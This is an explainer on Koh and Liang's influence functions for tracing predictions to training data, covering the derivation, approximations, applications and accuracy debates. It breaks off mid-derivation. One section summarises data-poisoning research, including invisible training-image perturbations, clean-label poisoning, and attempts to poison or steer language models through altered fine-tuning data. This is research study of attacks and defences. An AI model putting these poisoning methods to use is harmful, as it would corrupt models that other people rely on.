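# Koh and Liang's influence functions: tracing a model's predictions to its training data

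## What does an influence function measure, and how did Koh and Liang compute it?

Training data attribution means estimating how particular training examples affected a trained model's behaviour. When a spam filter makes an odd prediction, for example, its developers may want to know which labelled emails in the training data led to it. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which involves training the model again without one example and measuring the change. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 takes 50,000 training runs. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the already trained model. It is the rate at which the model's parameters, or its loss on a test example, change as one training example gets slightly more weight.

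Influence functions come from statistics and are older than deep learning. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) of Stanford University reduced the computation enough to use them on neural networks. They wanted to explain a prediction by asking what the model would have predicted had it never seen a particular training example. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), dates the revival of influence functions in deep learning to Koh and Liang's paper.

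### Origins in statistics

Robust statistics is the study of how far a few odd observations can throw off an estimate. The German statistician Frank Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the matter as a question about derivatives. Take an estimator T, meaning a rule that turns a distribution F of data into a number, such as the mean or the median. Now mix into F a small fraction t of extra data, all of it at one value x (δₓ stands for data concentrated at x). The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate moves:

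IF(x) = lim (t → 0) of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

For data that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the influence curve of the mean is x, so an outlier affects the mean more the further it lies from 0. The influence curve of the median is about 1.25 at every positive x and −1.25 at every negative x, so an observation at 1,000 affects the median no more than one at 2.

Two years earlier, Louis Jaeckel had reached much the same derivative by modifying the jackknife, in a Bell Laboratories memorandum titled *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (1972). The ordinary jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation omitted in turn, then combines the results to estimate the variance and bias of the estimate. Omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead reduced its weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction went to zero. He proved that, for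 suitably smooth estimators, the two versions agree on the variance in large samples. Jaeckel was interested in the combined result, whereas Koh and Liang were interested in the separate terms, one for each observation.

In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) used influence to find the few unusual cases that can dominate a least-squares fit. Their example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. According to Koh and Liang, the 1980 work involved 24 observations and 10 parameters, few enough for exact solutions. For the general formula they applied to machine learning, Koh and Liang credit a later book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982).

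### Deriving the formula

A model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of p slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum of R, all the slopes of R are zero. The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of R, evaluated at θ̂. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Near the minimum, R rises steeply in directions of high curvature and stays nearly flat in directions of low curvature.

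Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters θ̂_ε minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and at that new minimum the slopes must again vanish:

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

For small ε the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Write Δ for the difference θ̂_ε − θ̂, and replace both gradients by their straight-line approximations around θ̂:

[∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0

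Two terms drop out. ∇R(θ̂) is zero, because θ̂ was the minimum of R. The product of ε and Δ is negligible, because Δ itself shrinks in proportion to ε. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂). Multiply by the inverse of H, divide by ε, and the rate of change is

dθ̂_ε/dε at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Jaeckel's memorandum already contains the version with a single parameter, in which the inverse Hessian is just division by an average second derivative.

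A shift in parameters is hard to interpret in a model with thousands of them, so the quantity of interest is usually the loss on some test example. By the chain rule, that loss changes at the rate of its own gradient times the movement of the parameters:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The result is one number, I(z, z_test), for each pair of a training example z and a test example z_test. If it is positive, extra weight on z raises the test loss, so z is harmful to that prediction; if it is negative, z is helpful. Each example enters the average R with weight 1/n, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in test loss is −I(z, z_test)/n. Removing a helpful example should therefore raise the test loss.

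Without H⁻¹, the formula would be a dot product of two gradients, a measure of similarity in which examples that push the parameters the same way support each other. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. An example with a slope of 1 in both directions moves the first parameter at a rate of 0.1 and the second at a rate of 10, because the other examples constrain the first parameter much more than the second.

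Koh and Liang worked out the influence for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels, where it is a dot product of the training and test inputs with two corrections. The first gives more weight to training examples on which the model has a high loss. The second, the inverse Hessian H⁻¹, gives more weight to inputs that point in a direction where the rest of the data vary little. It can also change the sign of the influence. Pixel values are never negative, so the plain dot product would count every training image with the test image's label as helpful. With H⁻¹, some of those images can count as harmful.

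The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, which make up H. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, which makes the minimum unique and H positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction) and therefore invertible. Finally, the parameters must be exactly at the minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meets all three conditions. Neural networks generally do not, because their loss surfaces have many valleys and ridges, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and common components have kinks where derivatives do not exist.

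### A worked example

The formula is a straight-line approximation even when every assumption holds, and a very small dataset shows the error. Suppose the dataset is the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has one parameter θ, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The best θ is the mean, 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

The formula can estimate how the mean changes when the 10 is removed. The gradient for the 10 at θ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6, so extra weight on it moves θ at a rate of 6. Removal sets ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5, to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The formula underestimates the shift because it holds the curvature fixed, but removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, so θ moves further. For a mean, the true shift is always n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, which makes it a third larger with four points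 and almost the same with 50,000.

For a test point at 1, the loss at θ = 4 is 4.5 and its gradient is 3. The influence of the training point at 10 on this loss is therefore −(3)(−6) = 18, and the predicted change on removal is −18/4 = −4.5. The actual loss at θ = 2 is 0.5, a change of −4.0. The prediction is close because two errors partly cancel. The formula understates how far θ moves, and it assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial slope, when the slope flattens as θ approaches 1.

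The estimate is wrong for a test point at 3. The loss starts at 0.5 with a gradient of 1. The influence is 6 and the predicted change is −1.5, which would make the loss −1.0, but a squared error cannot be negative. The actual change is 0, because θ moves from one unit above the test point to one unit below it.

The formula is much more accurate for small changes in weight, which it was derived to handle. If the weight of the 10 is lowered by 0.01 instead of 0.25, the predicted change in loss at the test point 3 is −0.06, and the true change is −0.0588. An influence function is a slope at the current weights, so using it to predict the effect of removing an example means extrapolating along that slope. The extrapolation is short when each example carries a tiny share of the weight, and long for a small dataset, a large group of examples or a single example with an extreme effect on the model.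 People who want explanations are often most interested in that last kind of example.

### Avoiding the inverse

Inverting the Hessian H was not an obstacle in 1980. For a model with p parameters, building H from n examples takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. One of Koh and Liang's smaller models, a linear classifier of handwritten digits, had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training examples, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries and is hard even to store.

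The formula requires only the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which is H⁻¹ multiplied by one particular gradient, so H⁻¹ itself need not be computed. Computing H takes a lot of computation, but multiplying H by a given vector v takes little. The product Hv equals the gradient of the single number ∇R(θ)·v, so automatic differentiation software can compute it by differentiating twice, without ever forming H, in time per example proportional to p.

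H is symmetric, so it makes no difference whether H⁻¹ acts on the training gradient or on the test gradient. Koh and Liang attached it to the test gradient:

s_test = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), and then I(zᵢ, z_test) = −s_test · ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Solving for s_test is the hard part, and it must be done once for each test example. After that, each training example needs only one gradient and one dot product. Tracing a single prediction would take n solves if each training example needed its own.

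Koh and Liang described two methods for finding s_test using only Hessian-vector products. The first, conjugate gradients, treats the inversion as a minimization problem, because H⁻¹v is the vector u that minimizes ½uᵀHu − vᵀu. Each step of the algorithm needs one product with H. In exact arithmetic it finds the minimum in at most p steps, and far fewer usually give a good approximation. However, each step goes through all n training examples.

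The second method is LiSSA, a stochastic algorithm that Naman Agarwal, Brian Bullins and Elad Hazan had devised for optimization. It rests on an infinite series. For a number h between 0 and 2, 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, and with h = 0.5 the partial sums run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, on towards 2. The same series holds for matrices. LiSSA builds up the sum one term at a time, and at each step it replaces the full Hessian with that of a single training example z_s drawn at random:

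u₀ = v, and then uⱼ = v + (I − ∇²L(z_s, θ̂))uⱼ₋₁

Here v is the test gradient and I is the identity matrix. Each single-example Hessian equals H on average, so uⱼ also approaches H⁻¹v on average, with random noise. Koh and Liang ran the recursion for t steps, repeated it m times and averaged the results. Scoring all the training examples against one test example then takes on the order of np + mtp operations, and they found that mt of about the same order as n was enough. The whole calculation therefore takes roughly as much computation as a few passes through the data. They could also draw a small batch at each step instead of a single example to make the recursion more stable, particularly with non-convex models.

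The series converges only if the curvature is not too large. Koh and Liang assumed that no single-example Hessian has curvature above 1 in any direction. Where that fails, one can scale the loss down without changing the best parameters, but for many models nobody knows the right scale in advance, so it must be found by trial and error. Low curvature makes convergence slow. Zhu and Cangelosi write the recursion with a step size α and a small constant λ added to the curvature, and show that the error from stopping after J steps shrinks like the (J + 1)th power of M = I − α(G + λI), where G is a matrix closely related to the Hessian that has no negative curvature. If the scaled curvature in the flattest direction is 0.01, each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error there, and it takes about 460 steps to reduce it a hundredfold. Zhu and Cangelosi say the method usually needs hundreds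 to thousands of Hessian-vector products. Later curvature approximations were meant to reduce this computation.

### When the assumptions fail

Koh and Liang knew that neural networks, their main target, broke the conditions of the derivation, and they had a fix for each case. When the parameters θ̃ that training reached are not a minimum, the Hessian H may have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. Retraining has no nearby minimum to reach along such a direction, and the recursion diverges. Koh and Liang's fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted. With λ = 0.01, the value they used for a small convolutional network, a curvature of −0.005 becomes 0.005.

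Damping, however, most strongly suppresses movement in the flattest directions, where one example can move the parameters most. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, for example, a λ of 0.01 cuts the factor by which H⁻¹ multiplies a gradient from 10,000 to about 99. Damping corresponds to adding a penalty on distance from the trained parameters. The damped formula therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing as the effect of retraining, and its result depends on the λ the user picks.

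Incomplete training also leaves a gradient g = ∇R(θ̃) that is not zero. Here Koh and Liang offered an argument based on the Newton step, a jump to the lowest point of the local quadratic approximation. After extra weight ε on z, that step is approximately

−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̃)

The first term is the change that further training would have made anyway, and it is the same for every example z. The second is ε times the usual influence formula. So comparisons between training examples still make sense, provided the model is close enough to a minimum that one Newton step reasonably approximates further training. How well this holds for deep networks is an empirical question.

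Kinks needed another repair. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s is the margin by which the model gets an example right. The loss falls in a straight line until s = 1 and is flat afterwards. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian carries no information about how near an example is to the point where its loss would stop changing, and the influence formula greatly overstates the effect of removal. Koh and Liang kept the machine as trained and, for the influence calculation only, substituted a smooth curve:

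SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

As t approaches 0, the curve approaches the hinge. With t = 0.001 the two are hard to tell apart on a graph, but the smooth version has a second derivative near the kink. The influence estimates computed with it came close to the results of retraining. Koh and Liang suggested the same substitution for other models with non-differentiable parts. The rectified linear units in many neural networks have the same kind of kink.

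### Changing an example instead of removing it

The same derivation covers a different counterfactual, in which the example stays in the training set with altered contents. Let z consist of an input x and a label y, and let z_δ be the same example with its input changed to x + δ. Moving a small weight ε from z to z_δ shifts the parameters at the rate −H⁻¹[∇L(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]. Nothing in this expression requires δ to be small or the input to be continuous, so it applies equally to swapping a word or flipping a label. If the input is continuous and δ is small, the difference of gradients is approximately a matrix of mixed derivatives times δ, and the effect on the test loss is governed by

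I_pert(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)

where ∇ₓ differentiates with respect to the input. This is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the training input, or for each pixel if the input is an image. Multiplied by δ and divided by n, it predicts the change in test loss when z_δ takes the place of z. In the example of the four numbers, with the test point at 1, I_pert for the 10 is 3. Changing the 10 to 11 should therefore raise the test loss by 3/4, and the true increase is 0.78. For an image, the signs of the entries give the direction in which to nudge each pixel of a training picture so as to make the model do worse on a chosen test picture.

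## What did the 2017 paper use influence functions for?

Koh and Liang tried influence functions on four tasks. They compared how two image classifiers reach the same prediction, traced a hospital model's errors to a gap in its training data, looked for wrong labels in a spam dataset, and altered training images so that a model would misclassify a chosen test image. Every model they trained for these tasks was convex. The hospital and spam tasks used logistic regression. The image tasks used a large neural network, but Koh and Liang trained only its last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on the features that the fixed layers compute. The remaining model was a support vector machine. All of these models roughly meet the conditions of the derivation, once a smooth loss replaces the support vector machine's hinge loss. The four tasks therefore show what influence functions can do under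 favourable conditions, but do not establish that the method works when training adjusts every layer of a deep network.

### Comparing two classifiers

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One was Inception v3, a leading image-recognition network at the time, with only its top layer trained on the new task. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which classifies an image by how close its raw pixels are to those of the training images. They then picked a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and computed the influence of every training image on each model's prediction.

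For the support vector machine, influence shrank to almost nothing as the distance in pixels grew. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and nearby dogs mostly harmed it, so the model worked much like a search for the most similar pictures. In the Inception model, influence was much less related to pixel distance. The two most helpful training images suggested that the model relied on the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of the most helpful images were dogs.

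A training image of a dog can help a logistic regression model recognize a fish. Extra weight on the dog image shifts the model towards "dog" for images with similar features, and towards "fish" for images whose features point the opposite way (after the inverse Hessian has adjusted for the rest of the data). The helpful dogs had features very unlike those of the test fish, so a search for the nearest training images would have missed them. However, the comparison covers just one test photograph, so it doesn't measure how often the two models differ in this way.

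### Tracing errors to four patients

Models often do badly on people who are rare or unusual in the training data. Koh and Liang created such a failure on purpose to test whether influence functions could trace it to its source. They used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to train a logistic regression model, which predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days from 127 features, such as age, length of stay and test results. The data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

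Influence scores were much more informative about the cause than the model's coefficients, which a developer might check first. The coefficient for the feature that marks a patient as a child did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger ones. But for a randomly chosen child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital were harmful to the prediction, and the fourth was helpful. According to the input-perturbation formula, which breaks influence down by feature, the child indicator contributed a lot to these scores.

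The four children probably stood out because of the curvature of the loss. They were the only patients among 20,000 who provided any information about the child indicator's coefficient, so the training loss was nearly flat in that direction, and the inverse Hessian magnifies influence along flat directions. A coefficient shows how strongly a feature affects predictions, but not how few patients it was estimated from.

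Real faults would be harder to find than this one, because Koh and Liang already knew where it was and a single feature identified the affected group exactly. Their calculation also scored patients one at a time, although the four patients together caused the error. They left open how a whole subpopulation of patients affects a model.

### Finding wrong labels

Wrong labels are common in large datasets, and often nobody has time to recheck every label by hand. Koh and Liang used influence functions to decide which training examples a person should check first. They had no test example to explain, so they scored each training example by its self-influence, I(z, z), which is its influence on its own loss.

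When H is positive definite, self-influence is never positive, so the formula never predicts that removing an example will lower the model's loss on it. A large magnitude means that the model's fit to the example depends heavily on having trained on it. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 10 has a self-influence of −36 and the 3 has a self-influence of −1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would raise the loss on it from 18 to 27, but the loss would actually rise to 32.

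Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of 4,147 emails from the Enron spam dataset, and used logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a person who checks emails in ranked order and corrects any wrong label, and repeated this 40 times with different flipped labels. The simulated person could repair the dataset by checking fewer emails when they were ranked by self-influence than when they were ranked by highest training loss or checked at random.

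Ranking emails by loss is a serious alternative to ranking them by self-influence, because it needs no Hessian. Self-influence gives extra weight to emails with unusual words. A mislabelled email with such words can have a fairly low loss, since few other emails constrain how the model treats those words and training can fit the wrong label. Randomly flipped labels are probably easier to find than real labelling mistakes, which tend to occur on ambiguous emails.

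*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the experiment as an example of using influence functions to curate data. It also cites a 2025 robot-learning project in which Agia and colleagues identified harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original training data.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. By 2017 researchers knew that invisible changes to a test image could fool a classifier. Koh and Liang asked whether invisible changes to a training image could fool it on an unchanged test image. The input-perturbation formula gave them the direction to nudge each pixel. Because an image has so many pixels, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large effect on the prediction.

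Koh and Liang used the dog-and-fish classifier built on Inception, which classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked separately for a change to the training data that would flip the prediction after retraining. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of the predictions, or 57 per cent. Altering two flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. Altering a single training image also flipped 16 predictions at once in a set of 30 photographs of one author's dog.

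Measured in pixels, the altered images moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Measured in Inception's features, they moved by about that average distance, so a defender who examined the features might detect the change. Ambiguous images, on which the model has a high loss, were good targets, and the training image that flipped the 16 predictions showed both a dog and a fish. Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to make such attacks harder, because the altered image works by making the model overfit in a direction in which the other data vary little.

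Koh and Liang also required each altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original. Taken literally, this means an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the alteration, so the experiment is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical threat.

Koh and Liang pointed out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to an earlier one, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov derived in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) without influence functions, from the conditions that a trained support vector machine satisfies. In the 2012 examples, adding one image to the training set raised the error rate for distinguishing two handwritten digits from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. But the training set had just 100 images, the added image had a wrong label, and the alterations were easy to see (a 7 came to resemble a 1). Koh and Liang showed that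 the changes could be invisible and could work on an accurate classifier built on a neural network.

The small dataset and the fixed features made the attack much easier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked the same network on the same task without using influence functions. They added one correctly labelled image to the training set and changed the chosen prediction in all 1,099 attempts. They attributed this to the trained layer having more weights (2,048) than the training set had images (1,801), which let training fit every image, including the added one. *MetaPoison* (2020) also reports success on all the first ten targets when only the last layer was trained.

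When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a smaller network, adding a single image barely changed the decision boundary. Retraining instead changed the earlier layers, so their outputs for the added image no longer resembled those for the target. The researchers needed about 50 added images to reach success rates of up to 60 per cent.

### Poisoning research after 2017

Koh and Liang had mostly targeted single predictions. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attacks on a classifier's overall accuracy. The usual defence was data sanitization, which removes suspicious examples before training. They tested five such filters against three attacks, one of which used influence functions. Despite the filters, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the test error from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron spam and from 12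 to 29 per cent on film reviews. Filters that look for isolated points failed because several poisoned points close together look normal. Stronger regularization, which limits how far one example can move the model, could even make the classifier more vulnerable. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker had large advantages, including knowing the test data and the training procedure.

Researchers continued to doubt that influence functions could guide attacks on deep networks. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* concluded that influence functions do not effectively capture how modern networks depend on their data. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still called influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge.

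Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, had partial success using a later approximation to the Hessian that needs less computation. They trained a small image network on 45,000 pictures from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, altered 100 of the pictures, and repeated only the last of the ten passes through the data. They tested 200 images with each of the ten classes as a target, and the probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 trials. The target was the model's top prediction in 10 per cent of trials before the alteration, because one of the ten targets for each image is the class that the model already predicts, and in 37 per cent afterwards. The effects shrank when retraining lasted longer.

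Rosser and colleagues had much weaker results in language models. They trained a model with about 8 million parameters on simple stories and altered 100 documents to make one animal's name more likely in place of another's. The probabilities shifted in the intended direction in most trials, but predictions flipped at only 0.1 per cent of positions on average. Text comes in discrete units, which makes small changes difficult, and they suspect that errors in the curvature approximation add to the problem. They describe the effects as reliable only in image models, and see no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining or the training that follows it.

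Larger and more visible edits to training examples have had stronger effects in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to select 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples for four language models, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, even though influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of such changes. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 47 to 63 per cent. Rewriting randomly chosen examples raised it only to 50 per cent.

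Defenders use influence functions too. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for models that summarize text. It ranks training examples by the size of their average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then passes the top 20 per cent to a second filter that examines their meaning. But *Delta-Influence* reports that even leading influence methods often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned data responsible.

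### Artifacts in language data

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) was an early application of influence functions to a non-convex language model. The researchers studied BERT, a pretrained model, keeping the first eight of its 12 layers fixed and training the last four. They were looking for artifacts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that let a model get answers right for the wrong reasons. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier researchers suspected that models often answer "yes" just because the two sentences share most of their words.

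In one case, the model had to decide whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies that the secretary encouraged the manager. It correctly answered "yes". The most influential training examples were on unrelated subjects, but in all of them the two sentences shared many words, and in one pair they were identical. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when the model answered "no", so word overlap seemed to matter there too. Counting the model's "yes" and "no" answers could not have revealed this. The pattern was about a fifth as strong on ordinary sentence pairs not designed to test for word overlap.

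They also checked the scores by removing the 10 per cent of training examples that most supported each test prediction and retraining the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 11.6 per cent in natural language inference and 6.0 per cent in sentence sentiment classification. Removing a random 10 per cent raised confidence by 0.1 per cent in inference and lowered it by 1.7 per cent in sentiment. Removing the examples that most opposed the prediction raised confidence in sentiment by only 0.2 per cent. Scoring each test example took about ten minutes on one graphics card, even with a training set of only 10,000 examples.

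The retraining results suggest that the highest-ranked examples matter to the prediction as a group, but don't test the estimate for any single example. Han and colleagues also warn that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model relied on it.

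## Do the estimates hold in deep neural networks?

Researchers usually check an influence estimate by comparing the predicted change in test loss with the change measured after leave-one-out retraining. The two agree well for simple models and some small neural networks. In larger networks they often disagree, and researchers dispute whether the problem lies in the estimates or the test.

Most studies report a correlation between predicted and actual changes over a set of removed examples. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Both can be perfect even if every estimate is half the true size. The result also depends on whether researchers retrain from a warm start, which continues from the trained parameters, or a cold start, which restarts from the original initialization. Both lead to the same minimum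 if the loss is strictly convex, but in a neural network they can lead to different models.

### Checks in the original paper

Koh and Liang first tested logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For a test image that the model got wrong, they removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, which together sample fewer images than the 55,000 in the training set. A single run gave noisier results but still identified the most influential images. For a support vector machine with the smoothed hinge loss, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 over the 100 most influential examples.

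The hardest test used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images. The network had still not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, so the calculation needed damping. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. This was the paper's only evidence about a network with every layer trained, and the test conditions were favourable to the method. Koh and Liang retrained for only 30,000 steps, starting from the original network's trained parameters, which tends to keep the new model near the old one, where the formula applies. They also tested only the images with the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise.

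### Removing groups of examples

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues used logistic regression to study the group effects that the 2017 paper had left open. A group's estimated influence on a test loss is the sum of its members' influences, and this sum could be badly wrong. If a dataset contains ten nearly identical images, removing one changes little because nine remain, but removing all ten may change a lot.

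They built 1,700 groups of training examples in each of five datasets, and made most of the groups from similar examples. Each group contained 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a group was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predicted effects were often much too small.

The mean of a set of numbers shows how estimates can have the wrong size but the right ranking. Removing k of n numbers shifts the mean by exactly n/(n − k) times the predicted amount. If every group contains a quarter of the data, every true shift is a third larger than predicted, and the ranking is perfect. In a model with many parameters, this factor varies between groups. It is large when a group provides most of the curvature in some direction, because few of the remaining examples constrain the model there. Koh and colleagues used this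 to construct artificial data on which the estimates gave a poor ranking of groups or even had the wrong sign. They could not explain why the estimates were so much better on real datasets, and they did not test neural networks.

A Newton step is more accurate because it recomputes the Hessian without the group, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) compromises by taking a Newton step for each example separately and adding up the results. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) instead added a term for interactions between a group's members. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression on MNIST, this term improved the estimates' correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55 per cent. In deep networks, they found no good estimates with or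 without the term.

### Weak results in larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the first large set of retraining tests on neural networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, on which they could use networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, so errors in LiSSA could not explain a poor result. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the largest curvature of the loss rose.

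The MNIST test used the 40 most influential training images for the test image with the highest loss. With weight decay, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. But size was not the only factor. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.46 for ResNet-50. For the 13-layer VGG13, it was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without, so weight decay doesn't always help.

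The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the choice of images. Even in the small network, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it fell considerably when Basu and colleagues removed training images with low influence scores instead of those with the highest scores. The 0.86 in the 2017 paper therefore probably overstates the accuracy for a typical training image.

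Their largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. The correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. However, the retraining was noisy too. When they trained the model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that stands out against changes of that size, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the estimates.

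Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) use "fragile" in a different sense in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They tested whether the explanation for a prediction changed when they made changes to the test image that were too small to see and did not alter the predicted label. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers with only its last layer trained, an average of just two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after the image was changed were essentially uncorrelated.

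Both sets of scores may still have been accurate for their own images, since influence functions usually agree with retraining when only the last layer is trained. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that such results do not show that an interpretation method is broken, and they attributed the instability to the network. The instability is still a problem for anyone who shows users the top few training images as the reason for a prediction.

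### Doubts about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initializations. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation, and suggested that the earlier result came from too few repetitions. But they retrained only the last layer, which makes the problem convex or nearly so, and therefore easier than the original. Their result doesn't rule out an effect of depth when every layer is retrained. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that the estimates became much less accurate as networks grew.

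They blamed the validation procedure for at least some of this. In one comparison, two networks both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, although the estimates tracked the true changes well in one and deviated a lot in the other. During warm-start retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggested that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. If so, the retrained model was not the nearby solution that the formula assumes.

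Epifano and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that the explanations were inaccurate. That goes too far, because the estimates did badly in their own large networks and they could not say exactly where the procedure fails. Finding a fault in the test weakens the evidence against influence functions, but it is not evidence that they work.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues offered a more specific explanation. They moved from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each.

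They first retrained from the trained parameters instead of the original initialization, and called the resulting difference the warm-start gap. Next they added the penalty on distance from the trained parameters that damping implies, which produces the proximity gap. Third, to keep retraining from continuing the original training when it was incomplete, they replaced the training loss with a term that holds the model's predictions near their current values. They called the resulting difference the non-convergence gap.

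After these three steps, the retrained parameters are the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ D(yᵢ, ỹᵢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖²

Here θ̃ stands for the trained parameters, yᵢ and ỹᵢ are the outputs on example i with parameters θ and θ̃, and ε = 1/n corresponds to removing z. The middle term pushes up the loss on z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θ̃. The function D is a Bregman divergence:

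D(y, ỹ) = L(y) − L(ỹ) − ∇L(ỹ)·(y − ỹ)

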